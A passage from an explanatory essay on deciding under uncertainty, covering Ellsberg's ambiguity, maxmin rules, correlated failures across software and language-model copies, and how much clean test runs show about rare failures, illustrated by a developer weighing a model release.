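which contradicts the first choice. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair that payment is the same for both bets. One of Savage's conditions for consistent choice, part of what he called the sure-thing principle, is that a payment common to both options should not affect which one a person prefers.

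Ellsberg called this situation ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Savage had defended his conditions as ones people would want to follow on reflection, so Ellsberg put his bets to leading theorists and let them reconsider their answers. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to Savage's conditions. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg tested him in 1958, broke the conditions and stuck to their choices even after they understood this. A minority preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought these people just as reasonable.

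### The worst expected value

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that fits the common choices. The planner starts with a set P of probability distributions that she cannot rule out. She works out the expected value of each option under every one of them, notes the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest:

$$\max_a\ \min_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_p[U(a)]$$

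In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest expected value is $33.33 for "red" and $0 for "black", since the urn may contain no black balls. It is $33.33 for "red or yellow" and $66.67 for "black or yellow". So a person who follows the rule makes both common choices.

Now suppose the developer can only say that the probability of a flaw lies between 1% and 20%. The expected value of release is 8.9 at 1% and −12 at 20%. Withholding is worth 0 whatever the probability, so she withholds. With a single credence of 5%, she would have released the system.

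The decision here depends only on the top of the range. She withholds whenever it is above 1/11, the Bayesian's threshold, whether the bottom is 0% or 19%. She is still much less cautious than someone who follows maximin, which considers only the worst outcome. If her range ran from 1% to 5%, release would be worth at least 4.5 and she would go ahead.

A range also changes how she bets. The Bayesian betting argument assumed that she would buy and sell a ticket at the same price. With a range of 1% to 20%, she would pay at most $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the model is flawed, and sell one for no less than $20. At prices in between, she would decline to trade. Ellsberg showed in his doctoral thesis that people with such ranges can avoid a Dutch book.

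They can, however, miss a sure gain. Suppose a bookmaker offers her the ticket on "flawed" for $10, and the next day offers a ticket that pays $100 if the model is sound for $85. If she judges each ticket separately, she refuses both, because the first might lose her $9 on average and the second $5. But the pair costs $95 and is certain to pay $100. Any Bayesian would have bought at least one ticket. She would buy both if she considered them together, because their uncertainties cancel, but she would then have to keep track of how her bets are related.

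### The cheque and the euro

The obvious complaint about planning for the worst is that it is too cautious. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, part of a textbook on planning, discusses this complaint for maximin, which uses no probabilities at all. (He calls the method "nondeterministic", but it works equally well for deterministic systems.)

In LaValle's example, a friend offers you either a cheque for 1,000 euros or one euro in cash. There is a small chance that the cheque will bounce, so the worst-case planner takes the euro. She does this even if the friend is rich and careful with money, because her method doesn't use that information. For the euro to have the higher expected value, the cheque would have to bounce more than 99.9% of the time. LaValle points out that worst-case planning therefore amounts to a Bayesian calculation that puts nearly all the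 probability on the worst outcome, and that it is fair to ask what justifies those probabilities.

Gilboa and Schmeidler can answer the objection about the cheque. If the probability that it bounces is somewhere between 0.1% and 30%, the cheque's lowest expected value is 700 euros, so their planner takes it. The objection is stronger in the release example, where the developer with a range of 1% to 20% withholds, exactly as a Bayesian with a credence of 20% would. If the right probability is 5%, she gives up an expected 4.5 by withholding.

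Ellsberg's own rule is milder. He assumed that people usually have a best estimate, in which they have a degree of confidence ρ between 0 and 1. They give each option the value

$$\rho\times(\text{value on the best estimate})+(1-\rho)\times(\text{lowest value in the range})$$

and choose the highest. With a best estimate of 5%, release is worth 4.5ρ − 12(1 − ρ), which is positive once ρ exceeds about 0.73. So the developer should release if she is fairly confident in her 5%, and otherwise not. Ellsberg thought many people behave like this. They don't expect the worst, but they act as if it were somewhat likelier than their best estimate.

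This caution need not last, either. One clean audit like the earlier one lowers the top of her range to about 13%. A second clean audit of the same quality, with different blind spots, lowers it to about 8%, and she releases the system. Withholding it only while her evidence is thin seems reasonable when the loss would be ten times the gain.

### Who picks the range?

A developer who cannot justify 5% may not be able to justify "1% to 20%" any better. She would release the system if the top of her range were 9% and withhold it if it were 10%, though she could hardly defend one figure over the other.

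LaValle describes a similar difficulty with a robot that measures its distance from a wall by sonar. The sensor's specifications may suggest a limit on the error, but the sensor occasionally misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the planner allows for errors that large, worst-case reasoning makes the sensor useless. If she leaves them out, she cannot really guarantee the robot's performance. Choosing a range of probabilities raises the same problem. A range of 0% to 100% contains the right value but rules out every release, and a narrow range may miss the right value.

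Defenders can reply that a single number is even more arbitrary, because it excludes every other value. They can add that the developer only needs to know whether the top of the range lies above 1/11, not its exact value. This is a good reply when her evidence puts the top clearly on one side, but it doesn't help when reasonable people disagree about which side it is on. Suppose she asks ten experts and takes the range of their answers. If nine say 2% and one says 20%, she withholds, and the most worried expert has in effect decided alone. Ellsberg's rule would reduce that expert's influence, but then somebody has to choose ρ as well.

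### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had himself been drawn to the common choices when Ellsberg tested him, and had felt guilty about it. In 1961 he published an argument against them in the same issue of the journal as Ellsberg's article. It uses the four bets on the urn and a fair coin. In offer A, you get the bet on "red" if the coin lands heads and "black or yellow" if it lands tails. In offer B, you get "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. Someone who makes the common choices prefers what A gives her on heads and also what A gives her on tails, so it seems she must prefer A. But look at when each offer pays:

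| Ball drawn | Offer A pays on | Offer B pays on |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Heads | Tails |
| Black | Tails | Heads |
| Yellow | Tails | Tails |

Whatever the ball, both offers give exactly a 50% chance of $100. There is nothing to choose between them.

A coin can also remove the ambiguity from a single guess. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion, and you win if you name the colour of the ball drawn. If you pick the colour by tossing a fair coin, your chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so there seems to be no reason to pay extra to bet on an urn known to be half red and half black.

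Ellsberg answered that either the coin changed the choice he had asked about or the preference Raiffa recommended was not compelling. The first answer has some merit, because you face known odds before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads and you hold the bet on "black", you again don't know how many balls can win. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also gives both offers the same value, $50, so people who follow it can agree with Raiffa about the coin and still prefer "red" to "black". They have to give up the assumption that someone who prefers each part of a gamble must prefer the whole.

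Tossing a coin wouldn't solve the developer's problem. If she released the model on heads and withheld it on tails, her expected value would range from −6 to 4.45, which is half as wide a range as before but still includes negative values. The coin works in Raiffa's example because it mixes opposite bets, whereas the developer has no option that would produce a gain if her model is flawed.

### Paying not to know

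Good's theorem about free information assumes a single credence. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, have shown that planners with a range of credences may pay to avoid information.

Suppose, for example, that the developer knows so little about an experimental model that she puts the probability of a flaw anywhere between 10% and 90%. A colleague tosses a fair coin and covers it. The developer can buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Heads has a probability of one half, so the ticket is worth $10 more than it costs.

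The colleague knows whether the model is flawed. He offers to tell her, for free, whether the coin "matches" the model, meaning that either the coin shows heads and the model is flawed, or it shows tails and the model is sound. If he says yes, the coin shows heads exactly when the model is flawed, so the probability of heads is now somewhere between 10% and 90%. If he says no, heads means the model is sound, which gives the same range. Either way, the ticket might now lose her $30 on average, so she will refuse it. She can predict this before he answers, so if she follows the rule at each step, she should pay him up to $10 not to tell her.

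She could avoid this by deciding in advance to buy the ticket whatever he says. But then she must go through with a purchase that she would reject if she applied the rule again after his answer. A different reply is that Bayesians have the problem too. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even people who maximise expected value can be rationally required to refuse free information if they are not certain that they will update on it by Bayes' theorem. This defence is weaker than it looks, because those people have reason to distrust their own future reasoning. The developer in the example still pays not to hear the answer even if she is quite sure she will reason as she intends.

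This looks like the most serious drawback of using a range, but it does not make such planners averse to information in general. In the release example, a plan to commission the two audits described above and release only if both come back clean is worth at least 1.27 across her whole range of 1% to 20%. Withholding without an audit is worth 0, so she should be willing to pay for the audits.

### Betting on a die that has already landed

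The contents of Ellsberg's urn are fixed before anyone bets, just as a model's weights are fixed before release. Psychologists have tested whether the outcome being already fixed is enough alone to put people off betting, by comparing bets on fixed but unknown outcomes with bets on future ones.

In 1970 Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder asked people to bet on a die, some before the roll and others after it but before they could see the result. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, report that those who guessed before the roll were more confident and bet significantly more money, although the odds were the same. Rothbart and Snyder attributed this to magical thinking, a feeling that one can still influence a die that has not yet landed.

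Heath and Tversky tested a case in which that explanation is implausible. They offered 184 people $5 for a correct guess about a randomly chosen share, and let them choose between guessing whether it would rise or fall tomorrow and guessing, without checking the newspaper, whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. One in ten, chosen at random, played for the money. 67% preferred to guess about tomorrow. Ambiguity doesn't explain this either, because the participants knew as little about the odds for one day as for the other.

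Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people like to bet where they feel competent, and that they judge this by comparing what they know with what anybody could know. A wrong guess about yesterday's price makes them look ignorant because that price is in the newspaper, whereas nobody can look up tomorrow's price.

They tested the idea on 55 students, who answered 30 general-knowledge questions with four options each and rated their confidence in every answer. The students then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning matched their confidence. Someone who was 75% confident, for example, could instead draw from a bag of 100 numbered poker chips and win on any number up to 75. The students tended to choose the chips when their confidence was below 65% and their own answers when it was higher. If they had simply disliked unknown odds, they would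 always have chosen the chips. The students who played for money were overconfident, with an average confidence of 60% but only 47% of their answers correct.

Later studies suggest that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, depends a good deal on how the choice is presented. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found it when people compared a clear bet with an ambiguous one, but it seemed to disappear when each person judged only one of the two. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, looked for the point at which people become indifferent between Ellsberg's clear and ambiguous bets, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon.

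People seem to distinguish knowable from random uncertainty. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) review evidence for this in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, and Ülkümen, Fox and Malle look for the distinction in everyday language in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*. For instance, it sounds natural to say you are "90% sure" that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but odd to say there is "a 90% chance" that it is.

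These experiments don't settle what is rational. If Heath and Tversky are right, people who preferred to bet on tomorrow's share price rather than yesterday's wanted to avoid feeling foolish. Feeling foolish is a real harm to them, but it doesn't make a guess about yesterday any less likely to win. A developer might likewise fear a 5% probability of a hidden flaw more than a 5% chance of a random failure because people would blame her for missing the flaw, but her users face the same probability of harm in both cases. The experiments don't show that the Bayesians are right either, since a rule of reasoning can be correct even if most people break it. Ellsberg therefore relied on people who had thought the matter over, and even they disagreed.

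### Outcomes that nobody has listed

A planner with a range of probabilities still needs a list of outcomes to assign them to. The developer's list has only two entries, a sound model and a flawed one. Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, discuss decisions in which people cannot list every possible outcome. They reserve the word "ignorance" for such cases, as a third category beyond Knight's risk and uncertainty.

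The surprises of interest here are large ones that the person deciding has not even considered. Examples are the collapse of the Soviet Union and the discovery that a trusted business partner has been passing secrets to a competitor for years. A stock-market crash does not count, because anyone can imagine one. People could have foreseen some of these surprises with more effort, and missed others through wishful thinking, but some were beyond anybody's imagination. A person is in the worst position when they don't realise that their list of possibilities is incomplete, because they then see no reason to look further.

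As a quick first check, Roy and Zeckhauser suggest that a planner estimate how likely a surprise is in this kind of situation, without trying to identify it, and multiply that probability by how much the surprise would matter. If the result is small, she can decide in the usual way. If the developer thinks there is a 1% probability of some unlisted disaster with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, which cancels everything she could gain from a sound model. If the probability is 0.01%, the expected loss is 0.1, and she can ignore it.

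The 1% is hard to estimate. Roy and Zeckhauser acknowledge that most potential surprises never happen and that those that do are usually unique, so there is hardly anything to count. They also see no way to study surprises in a laboratory, because warning people that something unimaginable may happen would remove the surprise, so they turned to novels and plays instead. Worst-case reasoning does not help, because there is no limit to the size of a loss that nobody has imagined, and a planner who allowed for every possible size would never release anything.

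Finally, they advise changing the decision so that a surprise is less likely or does less damage. The developer could release her model to a tenth of her users first. She can do this without knowing what might go wrong, and if something does, she may find out before it affects the rest.

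## Whether failures average out over many uses

A trial release to a tenth of users protects the rest well against some flaws but hardly at all against others. Suppose a developer expects 10,000 uses of her model and thinks each has a 1% probability of failing. She might think failures are independent, like separate rolls of a hundred-sided die. Or she might have 1% credence in a shared flaw that would make every use fail, and think that without it the model never fails. Either way, the expected number of failures is 100. But if failures are independent, the trial will produce about 10 of them and the full release about 90 more, whereas a shared flaw would show up on the first use, before the model reached the remaining users.

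### One probability, two risks

The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. If each of 10,000 independent uses has a 1% chance of failing, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 failures, so the developer can be almost sure of seeing between 70 and 130. If there is instead a 1% chance that a shared flaw makes every use fail, she will see either no failures or 10,000, and the standard deviation is about 995.

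Most real cases lie somewhere in between. The correlation r between two uses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always turn out the same. If there are n uses, each with a probability m of failing, and every pair has correlation r, then

$$\text{variance}=n\,m(1-m)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

Each use adds m(1−m) to the variance of the total number of failures, plus r × m(1−m) for each of the other n − 1 uses. With 10,000 uses, r is multiplied by 9,999, so even a tiny r can add a lot to the variance. The table shows the effect when m is 1%.

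| Correlation r | Standard deviation of failures in 10,000 uses | Same, as a share of uses | Share in 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.33 points | 0.31 points |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1 | 995 | 9.95 points | 9.95 points |

Failures average out only in the top row, where a hundred times as many uses leave a tenth of the uncertainty in the failure rate. With a correlation of 0.01, the rate is still uncertain by one percentage point after a million uses. Even this small correlation means that once one use has failed, the probability that any other given use fails is m + r(1−m), or about 2% instead of 1%.

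### When the difference matters

If each failure costs a $50 refund, the expected cost is $5,000 whatever the correlation between failures. A company that could easily afford 10,000 refunds can plan for that average and ignore the correlation.

The correlation matters when losses grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose all 10,000 uses happen on the same morning, and one engineer repairs the failures one at a time, at a minute each. Each customer waits for their own repair and all those ahead of it, so k failures cause k(k+1)/2 minutes of waiting in total. The expected total is about 5,100 minutes if each use fails independently with 1% probability, and about 500,000 if there is a 1% probability that a shared flaw makes every use fail.

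Poincaré's life insurance company could pay a steady dividend because most of its customers died independently of one another. An insurer that paid $100 for each of the developer's failures would expect to pay $10,000, and if failures were independent it would rarely need more than $13,000. If the failures came from a shared flaw, it would have a 1% probability of owing $1,000,000. It could not reduce that risk by insuring more users of the same model, because they would all claim together. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, before which analysts used models that underestimated the probability of many subprime mortgages defaulting at once.

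Correlation can make failures more or less likely to exceed a fixed limit, depending on where the limit is set. If a regulator closes the service after more than 150 failures, the probability of closure is about one in a million with independent failures and 1% with the shared flaw. If a single failure is enough, closure is practically certain over 10,000 independent uses, but its probability is still only 1% with the shared flaw.

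A Bayesian can handle all these cases, but she has to work out how bad each possible total number of failures would be, not just multiply the harm from one failure by 100.

### What the first failure should change

De Finetti showed how to describe such beliefs without assuming that the model has an objective chance of failing. A series of uses is exchangeable for someone if she considers every order of the same results equally probable. For example, she gives "fail, succeed, succeed" the same probability as "succeed, succeed, fail". The uses don't have to be independent, so they are exchangeable for the developer whether she thinks the failures are independent or thinks a shared flaw might cause them.

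He proved that if a series is exchangeable for someone however long it continues, her credences are the same as if each use had an independent chance of failing, at a fixed rate that she does not know. Call the rate θ, and let F describe how she spreads her credence over its possible values. Her probability for any particular sequence of n results with k failures is then

$$\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta)$$

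So she can treat each use as a chance event with an unknown failure rate, even though the weights and inputs determine every result. In the urn model, the draws are independent for an engineer who knows the share of black balls, but for anyone else each draw is evidence about that share and so about the next draw.

The correlation in the variance formula now has a simple meaning. It measures how unsure she is about the rate:

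$$r=\frac{\text{variance of }\theta}{m(1-m)}$$

If she is certain that the rate is 1%, r is zero. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the variance of θ is 0.0001 and r is about 0.01. She should react very differently to the first result in each case:

| What she believes beforehand | Next use fails, after a failure | Next use fails, after a success |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is certainly 1% | 1% | 1% |
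| The rate is 0% or 2%, equally likely | 2% | 0.99% |
| A shared flaw has a probability of 1% | 100% | 0% |

A developer who is certain of the failure rate should treat the first failure as one of the hundred she expected, but one who was worried about a shared flaw should stop at once. If the uses come one at a time and she notices the failure, the flaw causes only one failure instead of 10,000. She can't limit the failures this way if thousands of copies start work at the same moment.

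In practice she is unlikely to be sure which situation she is in. Suppose she is nearly certain that failures are independent with a rate of 1%, but has a credence of 1 in 10,000 that a flaw in the model makes every use fail. A failure is 100 times as probable with the flaw as without it, so by Bayes' theorem, as long as every use has failed, each failure multiplies the odds of the flaw by 100. Her credence in the flaw rises to about 1% after one failure, 50% after two and 99% after three. If she had given the flaw a probability of zero, no number of failures would have changed her mind.

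Exchangeability is a judgement about what the developer knows, and it can be wrong. It fails for the leap-year program, whose results depend on the date, and for an agent whose notes grow from task to task. It also fails if she knows that the system fails more often on prompts in one language than in another. She can then treat the prompts in each language as a separate exchangeable series with its own unknown failure rate.

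### Programs by different people

In principle, engineers can avoid shared flaws by having separate teams each write their own version of a program. They then run the versions side by side and use the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before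 the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 as the number of inputs on which two or more would be expected to fail if the programs failed independently.

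About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines is correct with exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. A common background doesn't explain the overlap, because programs from the two universities also failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They caution that they tested only one problem and that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

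A new experiment makes it harder to dismiss the result as peculiar to 1980s students. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They varied the agent system, the language model inside it and the programming language, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the entry test. On a million shared inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Of 158 pairs of flawed programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

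Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, though a much smaller one would contain them.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and groups of three on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group on 419. Voting removes mistakes that only one member of a group makes, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones that members share. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs. Daniels and Tudor also cite a 1997 calculation by Les Hatton, based on the original students' programs, in which groups of three did five to nine times better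 than single versions. So separate versions are worth having, but multiplying their failure rates greatly overstates how safe they are together.

Independence is also hard to prove for programs that hardly ever fail. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

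### Copies of the same program

Many nuclear plants have protection systems with several redundant channels, so that one can fail without leaving the reactor unprotected. Although the hardware varies between channels, they often run identical software and may receive the same inputs. In the Brookhaven study for the NRC, analysts assume that channels with identical software fail together when they receive the same input, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the software has a one in 1,000 probability of failing when needed, four copies given the same input are no safer than one.

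This is assumed, not measured, and Brookhaven describes it as conservative. It may be too pessimistic for plants that use different software in different channels. It seems the right starting point for exact copies, given what happened to the two identical units on Ariane 5.

NRC staff can review a digital control system without first estimating how likely its copies are to fail together. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) states that traditional design analysis cannot predict the likelihood of these failures, but that it is possible to analyse their effects. Reviewers therefore ask what would happen to the plant if the copies did fail together, and whether another layer of protection would still work. Similarly, the developer can see that one engineer could not clear the queue of 10,000 failures, even if she doesn't know the probability of a shared flaw.

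Every copy of a language model also has the same weights, so a second copy given the same prompt is poor protection against a flaw in the first. A copy given a different prompt, such as a request to look for mistakes in the answer, may do better.

### Different language models

If the developer wants a more independent check, she could use another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this is likely to help by comparing hundreds of models on the same multiple-choice questions. When two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

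Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. A more accurate checker is therefore likely to share more of the mistakes that remain.

These percentages are not values of r, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. They also overstate how alike the models are, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people who had never met would often choose the same one. This hardly matters to the developer, because if her checker picks the same wrong answer for any reason, it will approve the mistake.

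Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. The models' agreement is partly reasonable, because some applicants don't suit the job. But an applicant whom one model misjudges can't count on the other firms to correct the mistake.

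Voting among models can even do worse than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Weaker models would lower the vote's accuracy even without shared mistakes. But 15 independent models that were each right 80% of the time would have a correct majority on more than 99% of questions.

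### One model, many attempts

The developer's main concern is her own model, and for that she needs to know how one model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, kept the model and the question fixed and changed the random seed, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. On two multiple-choice tests they also changed the worked examples in the prompt. They then divided the error into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

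$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

The division is simplest for a task that a model either passes or fails. If the model fails in a share q of its attempts, the error q splits into q² of consistent error and q(1−q) of inconsistent error. Two models could each fail 1% of the time on a set of 100 tasks. If the first always fails the same task and never fails the others, q is 1 for that task and all the model's error is consistent. If the second fails each task in 1% of its attempts, 99% of its error is inconsistent. A user who retries a failed task will nearly always succeed with the second model but never with the first.

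Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with OpenAI's o4-mini. When they averaged several answers to each question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. This is what the variance formula predicts if the answers to one question differ only through independent draws.

Hägele and colleagues also found that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures on difficult tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

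The experiments offer only limited support for such a forecast. To measure bias, the researchers needed tasks with a known right answer, and they believe the models' training had aimed at roughly the right goal on these tasks. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. An inconsistent error can also be irreversible. If an agent deletes a customer's files, averaging over 31 better attempts won't restore them.

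Failures can still be independent of each other when a model's errors are consistent. If a model always fails on the same 1% of prompts and 10,000 people choose their prompts independently, their failures are independent too, and a developer who knows the rate can expect 100 failures, give or take 10. But if a news story leads everyone to ask one of the questions the model always gets wrong, the same flaw produces thousands of failures at once.

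## What clean tests show about rare failures

Before release, the developer has test results but does not know her model's failure rate. The best possible result is no failures. How much she can conclude from a clean test depends on how many runs it included and what she believed before testing.

### Three divided by p

Suppose the model fails on a share p of runs, and the test runs are independent draws from the same source as real use, as the urn model requires. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs in a row are clean with probability

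$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

when p is small. The developer wants a test so long that a model with failure rate p would rarely get through it. If she accepts a 5% probability that it does, e^(−np) can be at most 1/20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so she needs 3/p clean runs. If she accepts only 1%, she needs the logarithm of 100, which gives 4.6/p.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 clean runs for 95% confidence and about 4,600 for 99% (Bishop and colleagues give 4,602). If one run fails, she needs about 4.7/p runs in total for 95% confidence, or 4,700 at this rate. If she retrains the model to remove that failure, she has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different model.

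"95% confidence" means that a model that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass the test only 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model fails less often than that also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

### Three thousand tests and a million uses

Developers often test a model a few thousand times and then release it to people who use it millions of times. Suppose a developer has a 5% credence that her model has a hidden flaw, as in the release example, and runs 3,000 tests without a failure. The table shows what she can conclude from the clean result, depending on how often the flaw would make the model fail.

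| Failure rate if the model is flawed | Probability that a flawed model passes all 3,000 tests | Average failures in a million uses | Her credence in the flaw after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 | 3.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 | 5.0% |

The test is very good at finding flaws of the first kind. It is nearly useless for finding the last two, because a model with either flaw would almost always pass. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million with 95% confidence, she would need three million clean runs, which is three times the number of uses.

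### The same tests, different beliefs

In practice she won't know what rate a flaw would produce, so she has to spread her credence over the possible rates. Suppose she considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Her probability for n clean runs is then

$$\int_0^1(1-\theta)^n\,d\theta=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

and her probability that m more clean runs will follow is

$$\frac{1/(n+m+1)}{1/(n+1)}=\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

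With 3,000 clean tests and a million uses to come, the probability that none of those uses will fail is 3,001/1,003,001, or about 0.3%. She should therefore be almost certain that at least one will fail.

A second developer gives half her credence to the model never failing and spreads the other half evenly, as before. A clean test was certain if the model never fails, but had a probability of 1/3,001 under the other half of her credence. By Bayes' theorem, her odds that the model never fails are now 3,001 to 1. Her probability that the next million uses will be clean is about 99.97%.

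These two developers saw the same 3,000 runs, but neither started from a sensible position, at least for a language model. The first had initially thought it 90% likely that the model would fail on more than a tenth of its runs, and the second had thought it 50% likely that the model would never fail. A third developer might compromise by starting with seven equally likely failure rates, from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million, each a tenth of the one before. Her answer is 34%, but it rises to 48% if she adds an eighth rate, 1 in 100 million. She can't use the tests to decide whether to add it, because a model with either of the two lowest rates would pass them nearly every time.

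### Very high reliability

The problem is worst for systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start from the requirement that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They defend the requirement by noting that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% probability of at least one such failure in 30 years.

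They then ask how long an engineer would have to watch a program to believe that it meets such a target. If she begins with no particular belief about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, her probability of at least t more clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

which has the same form as the first developer's answer. The program has even odds of lasting as long again as it has already lasted. For even odds of a billion clean hours, she would first have to watch a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

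An engineer who starts with a strong belief that a program is reliable needs less testing to reach her target, but the test then adds little to her confidence. In one example, the target is a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and the engineer can test it for only 1,000 hours. One starting belief that lets her reach the target already gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours. The clean test raises this to 50%.

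Such a belief could come from a good record with earlier products. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about how often a development method succeeds, and it then succeeds n times out of n. Her probability that it will succeed again is (n+1)/(n+2). If ten earlier models made the same way were all sound, the developer's probability of a flaw in the next one is 1/12, just below her threshold of 1/11. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, and companies usually build a new language model to do things the last one couldn't.

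Repairing faults also brings diminishing returns. In test records from a command and control system, the total testing time after the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After the 130th, it was 70 times. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers who achieved such extreme reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They think better statistics won't help, because the evidence is too scarce. They advise designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, never assumed that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

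### Making do with one belief

An expert who has to supply a whole spread of credence, as the three developers did, will mostly be making it up. Bishop and colleagues ask the expert for only one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000." They then calculate with the most pessimistic starting belief that fits the statement.

Before any tests, the most pessimistic belief puts the whole 99% at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on a program that always fails. If y is the claimed rate and x the expert's doubt, the probability that the next run fails is at most

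$$x+y-xy$$

which here is about 1 in 95. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. To claim 1 in 1,000 on this basis without testing, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000.

A few clean runs help a lot, because they rule out programs that fail all the time. After 50 clean runs, the worst case improves to about 1 in 1,750. Further clean runs barely improve it, and it never gets below 1 in 2,000, because under the most pessimistic belief no lower rate is possible. The expert can remove this limit by giving some probability to the program being perfect. If that probability is 50%, 3,000 clean runs bring the worst case down to about 1 in 11,000. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could plausibly believe this of a very simple, formally verified program, which does not describe any language model.

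They also warn that a starting belief that is pessimistic about the next run may be optimistic about a long series of runs. The second developer's 99.97% shows how much this matters. She put half her credence on a perfect model and spread the other half evenly over possible failure rates, so nearly all of that second half was on rates that 3,000 tests would have exposed. If she had instead put the second half on a rate of 1 in 150,000, her probability of a clean million would fall from 99.97% to 51%, even though her starting credence in a perfect model would be the same. A model with that failure rate passes all 3,000 tests 98% of the time, then almost certainly fails at least once in the next million uses.

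### Error bars for a fixed model

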